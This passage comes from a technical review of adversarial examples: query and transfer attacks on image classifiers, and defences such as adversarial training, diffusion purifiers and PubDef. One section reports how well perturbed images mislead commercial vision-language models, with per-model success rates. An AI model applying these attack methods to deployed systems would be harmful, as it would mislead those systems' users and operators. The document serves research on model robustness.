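An attacker who can query the target doesn't have to rely on transfer alone. If the target returns its scores, the attacker can change one pixel value slightly, measure how the scores change, and repeat this for every value to estimate the gradient. For an ImageNet image, this takes about 150,528 queries per gradient. Restricting the search to a $k$-dimensional subspace reduces the number to about $k$, but the attacker estimates only the part of the gradient that lies inside the subspace.

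*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* analyses this trade-off for classifiers with two classes. Let $\eta(x)$ be the gradient direction at $x$, scaled to length one, and let $\Pi_V$ keep only the part inside the subspace $V$. The paper calls $V$ adversarially viable, with parameters $\alpha$ and $\delta$, if

$$\Pr\big[\|\Pi_V\, \eta(x)\| \ge \alpha\big] \;\ge\; 1-\delta.$$

For a linear classifier, an attacker limited to perturbations of L2 norm at most $\varepsilon$ can then fool at least a share $p - \delta$ of images, where $p$ is the share that lie within $\alpha\varepsilon$ of the boundary. Similar bounds hold for nonlinear classifiers whose gradients change slowly enough.

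For a random subspace, $\alpha$ is about $\sqrt{k/d}$, which agrees with the law that Fawzi and colleagues derived. Searching 1% of the dimensions cuts the queries needed to estimate each gradient a hundredfold but makes the necessary change only ten times as long, which is still small for an ImageNet image. The paper's example is SimBA, a query attack that can succeed over 98.6% of the time while changing as few as 1,665 random coordinates. By the formula, this restriction makes the necessary change about 9.5 times as long as an unrestricted one.

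A well-chosen subspace can be far smaller. The paper considers the $k$ directions along which the gradients at different images vary most. If their variances add up to $s$, the subspace is viable for any $\alpha$ below $\sqrt{s}$, with

$$\delta = \frac{1-s}{1-\alpha^2}.$$

If 100 directions give $s = 0.8$, then for at least 73% of images, the gradient's projection onto the subspace is at least half as long as the gradient. For those images, fooling a linear classifier from within the subspace would require a change at most twice as long as the shortest one possible. With 100 random directions, the change would need to be about 39 times as long as the shortest one.

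Some query attacks look for such a subspace using a surrogate, an independently trained network that helps decide where to search, while others search only smooth, low-frequency patterns. The surrogate's directions only have to contain enough of the target's gradient for queries to reveal the rest, so they can be useful even if they don't fool the target by themselves.

The theory covers networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values. It doesn't cover fully trained networks in general, but the measured success rates were still above the predicted minimum for one that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 8s.

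### Any wrong label or a chosen one?

The benchmark shows a large gap between untargeted and targeted attacks. The table again gives average success on the seven unseen, undefended networks.

| Attack from a ResNet-50 | Any wrong label | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| Random transformations and perturbations (OPS) | 96.5% | 23.7% |
| Learned combinations of transformations (L2T) | 85.5% | 77.6% |
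| Elastic warping of the image (DeCoWA) | 81.8% | 25.9% |
| Internal features (BFA) | 80.7% | 3.7% |

The targeted attacks ran for 300 steps and the untargeted ones for 10, so a shorter search doesn't explain the targeted attacks' lower success rate. The gap also varies greatly between attacks. OPS was the best at causing any error, while L2T lost only 8 percentage points when it had to produce a chosen label. Wang and colleagues write that an attack designed for targeting had the best targeted results in this group, but in their figures it averaged 41.3% across all the models, compared with 56.6% for L2T.

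One of the five defended models in the benchmark was an adversarially trained network. It gave the attacker's chosen label at most 0.3% of the time under every attack except OPS, which succeeded 45.2% of the time. OPS succeeded more often on this network than on any undefended network except the surrogate, which is odd enough to need an independent check.

A high targeted transfer rate is better evidence that models share adversarial directions than a high untargeted rate. A perturbation that just damages the image can cause errors in many networks, but it is unlikely to make them all output the label the attacker chose from a thousand.

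### Commercial vision-language models

Vision-language models take an image and a written request and reply in text. They have no fixed list of classes, so researchers usually choose a second, unrelated image and try to make the model describe the first as if it were the second. Researchers can't inspect commercial models, so they use several openly available image encoders as surrogates and alter the first image to bring its features in those encoders closer to the second's.

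In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested 1,000 image pairs on each of eleven commercial models, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Each target model described the altered image and the second image, and GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A rating of at least 0.5 counted as success.

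| Developer | Models in the main test | Models added in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 67.2%; GPT-5.5: 69.6% | Three versions of GPT-5.6: 55.7% to 61.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 74.4%; Claude Opus 4.8: 82.2% | Claude Opus 5: 75.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: 78.9%; Gemini 3.5 Flash: 77.6% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 81.2% |

Chance matches can't explain these rates, because one older attack succeeded only 0.1% of the time under the same test. Newer models were not consistently harder to fool. The GPT-5.6 models resisted better than their predecessors, but Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly worse than the earlier Gemini models. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) also found that small models in the GPT-5 series resisted transferred attacks better than those in the GPT-4.1 series.

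In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) report success rates of 93% on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 without querying these models. When they used 121 queries per image to find which parts of the picture mattered most to the target model, the rates rose to 97%, 85% and 70%. They counted a similarity rating of 0.3 as success, which is a loose standard. They also assigned three keywords to each chosen image. Even with the queries, GPT-5's descriptions matched all three only 22% of the time, which means many of the successes were only partial matches.

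Success rates from different papers are not comparable. Jia and colleagues tested one of their earlier attacks, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested it at the same nominal budget. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, it succeeded 34% of the time in the first test and 84% in the second. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 47% in the first and 20% in the second. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's looser standard could explain their higher rate on Gemini but not their lower rate on Claude. The two groups also used different surrogates, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested only 100 pairs.

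Attackers also find it easier to cause some error in commercial models than to cause a specific one. In *SGHA-Attack* (2026), altered images fooled Claude 3.5 in some way 67% of the time but produced the attacker's chosen description only 26% of the time.

### What limits transfer

Most of these results depend on large budgets. In the tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues described in the previous section, even an attack designed for transfer lost most of its success when the budget fell from 16/255 to 4/255. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also acknowledge weaker results at small budgets.

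People can often see the larger changes. Shaar and colleagues showed eight participants single images and asked whether each was original or modified. The participants judged 91.5% of unaltered photographs to be original, but only 19.0% of images from the latent-space attack and 19.2% of those from a pixel-based attack with a budget of 16/255. They judged 57.0% to be original when the attack used an image generator to make its changes look natural, but that attack transferred far less often. The sample is small, though the difference from unaltered photographs is large. A visibly modified image can still have an obvious correct label, so misclassifying it is still an error, but such errors are weaker evidence about the regions very close to ordinary photographs.

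Transfer also becomes harder as the target differs more from the surrogates. In the benchmark, the momentum attack from a ResNet-50 fooled another convolutional network, VGG-16, 57.9% of the time, but ViT only 14.5%. When the attack using the plain ensemble of four convolutional networks aimed for a chosen label, it produced that label more than 98% of the time on three of those networks, but less than 1% of the time on every transformer. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) attributes the difficulty of attacking commercial models to the same cause, and uses both an ensemble and random transformations to compensate.

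Some models resist attack for reasons that are not yet clear. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), a targeted attack succeeded more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, a small open model, at the larger budgets. On Phi-3.5-Vision, another small open model, the success rate stayed around 2% at every budget.

Many researchers test perturbed images with fractional pixel values, which an ordinary image file can't store. Rounding them to whole numbers can erase some of the smallest adversarial changes to ImageNet photographs, but it has little effect on a change of 16 steps. Wang and colleagues recommend saving adversarial images as ordinary files before testing them.

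Other image processing weakens attacks more. Jia and colleagues' attack succeeded 85.5% of the time against six commercial models, on a sample of 100 pairs. JPEG compression lowered this rate to 80.3%, and replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood lowered it to 60.5%.

A printed picture must also work at different distances and angles, in different light and through different cameras. Zhang and colleagues treat this physical robustness as separate from transfer between models. An attacker can average over simulated versions of these changes, as the transformation attacks do with resizing. But requiring a perturbation to survive all of them and also fool several models leaves fewer directions that work.

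## Does robust training remove these regions?

Adversarial training moves adversarial regions away from most images but does not remove them. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, perturbations within the usual budgets still fool the best robust classifiers on about a fifth of the test images they classify correctly when unperturbed. Beyond those budgets, errors again lie in many directions. Robust models also share some of their remaining weaknesses, though estimates of the overlap vary widely with the kind of defence and the test.

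### What adversarial training constrains

Adversarial training adjusts the weights to minimize the highest loss that any permitted perturbation can cause, averaged over the training images. A loss of $\ln 2$ means the correct class has a probability of one half. If the highest loss for an image is below $\ln 2$, the correct class has more than half the probability everywhere within the perturbation budget, so no adversarial region can exist there.

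Engineers can't compute this maximum exactly for a deep network, so they use a short attack instead. The four robust ImageNet classifiers that Reznik and colleagues examined had been trained against only three steps of projected gradient descent. A network can resist such an attack and still fail at a point the attack didn't reach.

The objective also covers only the areas around the training images. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 lets each of the 3,072 values vary over at most 16/255 of its range, so the boxes around all 50,000 training images together fill less than one part in $10^{3600}$ of the space of valid images. Robustness around new photographs therefore depends on extrapolation, as accuracy does, and the blind spots that Zhang and colleagues found show that this extrapolation can fail suddenly.

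### Boundaries that are farther away and flatter

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 0.5. It runs the same search on both networks, looking for successive orthogonal adversarial directions around 100 test images. The last column of the table is calculated from the published accuracies.

| L2 length | Ordinary network, directions 1 and 10 | Robust network, direction 1 | Robust network, direction 10 | Successful directions among the robust network's first ten |
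|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0% and 0.0% | 65.4% | 87.2% | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.0% and 0.0% | 36.3% | 73.6% | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.0% and 0.0% | 2.7% | 17.3% | 8.6 |

Of the 100 images tested on the robust network, 28 still had an adversarial direction within the perturbation budget used in training. At a perturbation length of 2, an average of 8.6 of the first ten directions caused an error, close to the ordinary network's 9.2 at a length of 0.25. By this comparison, adversarial training moved the boundary roughly eight times farther away without much reducing the number of directions that lead to it. For both networks, the search reached its limit of 50 orthogonal directions per image.

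Some of these longer changes alter what the picture shows. Paiton and colleagues describe a ship that, after a change of length 1.12, a person might mistake for a car at first glance, and a horse that is still clearly a horse after a change of length 1.2. The robust network's perturbations often had recognisable content, such as wheel-like shapes added to boats that the network then classified as cars. This is consistent with the recognisable samples from the most robust networks' perceptual manifolds. When a network misclassifies an image changed in this way, the error is less clearly a mistake than one caused by invisible noise.

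The robust network's boundary was also flatter, near adversarial examples and between pairs of test images. Some of this flattening could come simply from the boundary being farther away, because enlarging any shape eightfold divides its curvature by eight. A measure that doesn't depend on scale gives better evidence that the shape changed. Within each image's subspace, Paiton and colleagues divided the largest boundary distance they sampled by the largest distance along the directions that defined the subspace. This ratio was consistently lower for the robust network, so its boundary's distance from the image varied less with direction.

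Adversarial training usually increased the variety of wrong classes near an image. Paiton and colleagues measured this variety by entropy, which is zero if every direction leads to the same wrong class and highest if all nine wrong classes are equally common. For ResNet-50, entropy rose for eight of the ten original classes, including deer (from 1.41 to 1.98), and fell for birds and ships. For WideResNet-70, a larger network, it rose for only six. Entropy for cats rose from 1.56 to 1.97 in ResNet-50 but fell from 1.53 to 1.41 in WideResNet-70. With ten images per class, the evidence for a general effect is weak.

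### The highest robust accuracies

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The table shows the most robust model in each category.

| Dataset and budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
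| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

CIFAR-100 has small images, like CIFAR-10, but 100 classes. All four models use MeanSparse, a method from 2024 that modifies a robust network after training. The newest model on the leaderboard also dates from 2024, so researchers may have reached higher figures elsewhere. A stronger attack could lower these figures. RobustBench invites attacks designed for individual models, partly because developers might otherwise tune their defences to AutoAttack.

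Robustness still reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel matched nearly every robust model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the robust models were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The ImageNet comparison is better controlled because every pair had the same architecture, whereas more than half of the CIFAR-10 pairs had only similar architectures.

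### Testing whether robust models fail together

If robust training leads different networks to rely on similar features, their remaining errors may also lie in similar directions. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested this idea in July 2026. The two previous sections covered the same study's results for ordinary ImageNet networks. The attacker in the study has full access to one surrogate network, but cannot combine several surrogates and gets no gradients or outputs from the target.

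They distrust the common test in which any wrong label counts as success at a budget of 16/255. A change that large can damage a picture enough to confuse many networks, even if the networks share no adversarial direction. Results under this test also depended heavily on the surrogate, the network used to create the attack. Attacks created by projected gradient descent on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other ordinary networks 6.2% of the time, while those created the same way on a robust Swin-B, a type of transformer, fooled ordinary networks 78.5% of the time.

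Perturbations from robust networks tend to alter visible features, and ordinary networks may use those features too, so the second figure may not be a result of general damage. Adding each perturbation to a different photograph would help distinguish the two explanations, because the perturbation would do similar damage without being fitted to that photograph.

Wang and colleagues therefore used stricter tests:

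- Their main test accepts any wrong label but limits the budget to 4/255.
- A targeted test at 16/255 requires the attacker's chosen label, which general damage is unlikely to produce.
- A third test pairs an ordinary and a robust network with the same architecture. In both directions, transfer between two ResNet-50s was weak: 0.4% from the ordinary network to the robust one and 5.6% from the robust to the ordinary.

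They also planned to use only images that every system in a comparison had classified correctly before the attack.

### Sensitivity maps

To compare networks directly, Wang and colleagues reduced each network's gradient to a map of three values. If $g_j$ is the gradient of the loss for pixel value $j$, the map has the entry

$$s_j = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } g_j > \tau, \\ -1 & \text{if } g_j < -\tau, \\ \;\;\,0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad \tau = 10^{-5}.$$

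The cosine similarity between two networks' maps, averaged over 100 images, was near zero when one or both networks were ordinary. It was consistently positive when both were robust, even when their architectures differed. The robust networks' sensitive pixels were concentrated on the object in the picture.

Transfer followed the same pattern, though the rates were low. At 4/255, adversarial examples made for one robust classifier with projected gradient descent fooled another only 5.8% of the time on average. But these networks are hard to fool even with full access to the target, where the attack succeeded on between 14.2% and 42.0% of images. Wang and colleagues divided each transfer rate by the target's direct rate, which gives an average of about 18% for pairs of robust classifiers.

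This ratio probably overstates how many directions the networks share. The images that a robust network misclassifies at 4/255 are those closest to its boundary, and an image that is difficult for one network is often difficult for others. A perturbation that points only roughly the right way might change how they are classified. The sensitivity maps are better evidence of shared directions, because unrelated signs would cancel and bring the similarity close to zero.

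Wang and colleagues found much higher ratios when they attached three robust image encoders, one at a time, to the same vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. A perturbation made with one encoder, FARE, caused wrong answers to 11.6% of questions when the model used another, SimCLIP, compared with 12.8% for a direct attack through SimCLIP. Perturbations made with the ordinary CLIP encoder almost never transferred to the robust ones. But the robust encoders are all versions of CLIP with further adversarial training, so they share an architecture and starting weights as well as a training goal.

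Robust classifiers do not share all their boundaries. Reznik and colleagues searched an image generator's inputs for pictures that two robust ImageNet classifiers would label differently, each with high confidence. If classifier $f_1$ should see class $A$ and classifier $f_2$ class $B$, the search minimises

$$-\log f_1(A \mid x) - \log f_2(B \mid x).$$

They collected 1,008 such images, covering all six pairs of the four classifiers, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier agreed with the participants between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, so none did clearly better than the others. That similarity is more informative than the average, which had to be 50% because exactly one classifier in each pair matches any given answer.

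Another 17 robust models, which were not used to make the images, agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Some of the errors are therefore specific to the attacked pair, but other robust models share part of the mismatch. The generated images can be far from any photograph, so they show where boundaries differ but not how often they differ within a small perturbation budget.

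### Purifiers in front of one classifier

Purification, another kind of defence, is meant to remove the adversarial perturbation from an image before an ordinary classifier processes it. A purifier can blur the image or compress it as a JPEG. Diffusion purifiers add random noise and then remove it with an image generator, which may remove the perturbation too.

Wang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 through DDIM, a diffusion purifier with only three cleaning steps. They used projected gradient descent and averaged the loss over five random runs of the purifier. They then ran the adversarial images through eight other purifiers, each connected to the same ResNet-50. The table shows the share of images misclassified with a perturbation limit of 4/255.

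| Purifier at the target | Attack on the classifier alone | Attack through DDIM | Attack through a mean filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 31.4% | 94.2% | 100.0% (same purifier) |
| Gaussian noise and filter | 32.8% | 96.2% | 100.0% |
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 82.2% | 35.8% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 63.6% | 7.4% |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 80.8% | 44.4% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 58.0% | 8.8% |
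| DCDefense | 6.0% | 69.6% | 9.8% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 91.2% | 13.2% |

Wang and colleagues report an average of 80.4% for the attack through DDIM, including a test with no purifier. The average for the eight purifiers alone is 79.5%. Even without an attack, the purifiers made the classifier wrong on 2.2% to 13.0% of the images. Neither correction changes the result much. General damage isn't a plausible explanation either, because a targeted attack at 16/255 produced the chosen label about 81% of the time across the same eight purifiers.

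The shared ResNet-50 matters more, but it can't explain why the attack through DDIM defeats DiffPure 63.6% of the time and the one through a mean filter only 7.4%, because the classifier is the same in both cases. The choice of purifier clearly affects transfer, as Wang and colleagues argue.

But the shared classifier could account for much of the high average. The attacker knows the exact classifier, so the perturbation only has to survive a different purifier. The adversarial region may belong to the ResNet-50, with each purifier failing to move the image out of it. When the target was a different ordinary classifier, projected gradient descent from a ResNet-50 succeeded only 2.8% of the time at the same budget. Wang and colleagues did not test a second classifier behind the purifiers. Their result therefore shows a serious risk in putting a private purifier in front of a public classifier,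 but it doesn't establish the same risk when the classifier is private too.

The purifiers' sensitivity maps don't settle the matter. JPEG compression has no usable gradient, so Wang and colleagues added random noise to each image and recorded how the cleaned output changed. They labelled each pixel value 0 if its output hardly moved, −1 if it always moved the same way regardless of the noise's sign, and +1 otherwise. All pairs of purifiers had positive similarity. However, these labels show where noise still affects the output, not which change would fool the classifier. They can also agree by chance. If two purifiers' maps were each 90% +1 and 10% −1, with the −1 labels in unrelated places, their similarity would be 0.64.

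### Training against public models

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PUBDEF*, started from a narrower threat. They assumed that an attacker can use any public model as a surrogate but can't train one, see the target's weights or send it many queries. A defender who accepts these assumptions doesn't need to protect the entire box around each image. PubDef trains a network on both unaltered images and adversarial images made in advance from a few public models:

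$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[ L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \sum_i \pi_i \, L\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{adv},i}), y\big) \Big].$$

Here $x_{\text{adv},i}$ comes from public model $i$, and the weights $\pi_i$ add up to one. The adversarial images don't depend on the network being trained, so the formula has no inner maximum. Choosing one public model at random for each training step worked about as well as more elaborate schemes.

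Sitawarin and colleagues used four public models for CIFAR-10 and three each for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They chose models with different training methods: ordinary training, adversarial training under the L-infinity or L2 norm, and training to resist corruptions such as blur. They then combined 24 public models with 11 attack methods to make 264 transfer attacks. The table shows accuracy on unaltered images and under the most successful attack.

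| Dataset | No defence | Best adversarially trained model of the same architecture | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% / 0.0% | 85.3% / 68.8% | 96.1% / 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% / 0.0% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 76.2% / 50.8% |
| ImageNet | 80.4% / 0.0% | 63.0% / 36.2% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

PubDef had been trained on only three or four of these attacks. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.3% under the strongest of those, so the other 260 lowered it by a further 1.7 points. On ImageNet, attacks it hadn't been trained on lowered its accuracy by a further 7.6 points. Attacks that combined four public models were no more effective on CIFAR-10 than the best single-model attack.

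The adversarial regions are still there, however. Projected gradient descent reduced PubDef's accuracy to 0% when the attacker had access to its weights. An attack that used 1,000 queries reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained model. Adding random noise to the inputs raised PubDef's accuracy under this attack to 79.8% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images to 88.9%.

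PubDef therefore protects against directions that attackers can find using public models. An attacker might find others by training a new surrogate with the PubDef recipe, but Sitawarin and colleagues assume that attackers won't do this. If Wang and colleagues are right that similar training creates similar weaknesses, such a surrogate would be the most important one to test.

### Do the transferred perturbations lie in a small subspace?

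PubDef's success on new attacks led Sitawarin and colleagues to suspect that transferred perturbations occupy only a few dimensions. They made all 264 perturbations for three CIFAR-10 test images and grouped them by how the surrogate model was trained. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions that account for as much of the variation as possible. In the L-infinity and L2 groups, the first direction accounted for about 20% of the variance, and about 15 directions accounted for 90%.

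These values are small next to 3,072 dimensions, but the number of perturbations limits how large they can be. A group with four surrogate models and 11 attacks has only 44 perturbations, which can span at most 44 dimensions. Different attacks on the same model also tend to produce related perturbations. The count of fifteen directions could therefore partly reflect how few surrogates each group contained. Three images are also too few to show how much the result varies.

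Across all the CIFAR-10 test images, pairs of perturbations had an average cosine similarity of 0.23 within the L-infinity group, 0.24 within the L2 group, and 0.04 within the group of ordinary models. This agrees with the sensitivity maps, so both studies found more shared directions among adversarially trained networks than among ordinary ones.

Training PubDef against a single L2-robust model gave over 80% accuracy under attacks from the L-infinity group, but training it against an L-infinity model gave little protection from the L2 group. This would make sense if the L2 models' perturbations included most of the directions found in the L-infinity models' perturbations, plus others.

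### Making models fail differently

Wang and colleagues recommend developing defences with different weaknesses. Switching at random among existing defences isn't enough if one perturbation defeats most of them. If a system chose one of the eight purifiers at random for each image, the attack through DDIM would still succeed 79.5% of the time.

Two earlier methods, DVERGE and TRS, train several networks together so that an attack on one is less likely to fool the others. TRS does this by penalising the size of the networks' gradients and the cosine similarity between them. Sitawarin and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10 under the same 264 attacks. They also tried Frozen TRS, which trains one network to have different gradients from those of a set of fixed public models.

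| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under the strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| TRS | 90.7% | 30.1% |
| DVERGE | 88.6% | 33.4% |
| Frozen TRS | 86.1% | 49.9% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6% | 59.6% |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% | 66.7% |
| Adversarial training of one network | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% |

Diversity helps considerably compared with no defence. The gains for TRS and Frozen TRS may also come from smaller gradients, which make a network harder to fool in every direction. On CIFAR-10, neither combination of diversity and adversarial training did better than the single adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, TRS with adversarial training did better than the single network (39.1% compared with 32.8%), but its accuracy on unaltered images was about five points lower. The single network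 came from separate work, so differences in training may explain part of either result.

Sitawarin and colleagues also found, in one test, that a single broadly trained model resisted attacks better than a random choice among specialised ones. They trained four networks, each to resist attacks from a different public model, and calculated the best random strategy for choosing among them. When the attacker also chose surrogates optimally, the defender's expected accuracy was 73.0%. A single network trained against all four public models was 90.4% to 96.3% accurate, depending on which of the same attacks it faced.

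The data may also limit how different accurate models can be. In the XOR task that Tramèr and colleagues built, two models could fail in different directions because the images contained a second pattern that predicted the label. Penalizing similar gradients can push networks towards different features only if the data contain enough useful ones. Otherwise, the penalty is likely to reduce accuracy.
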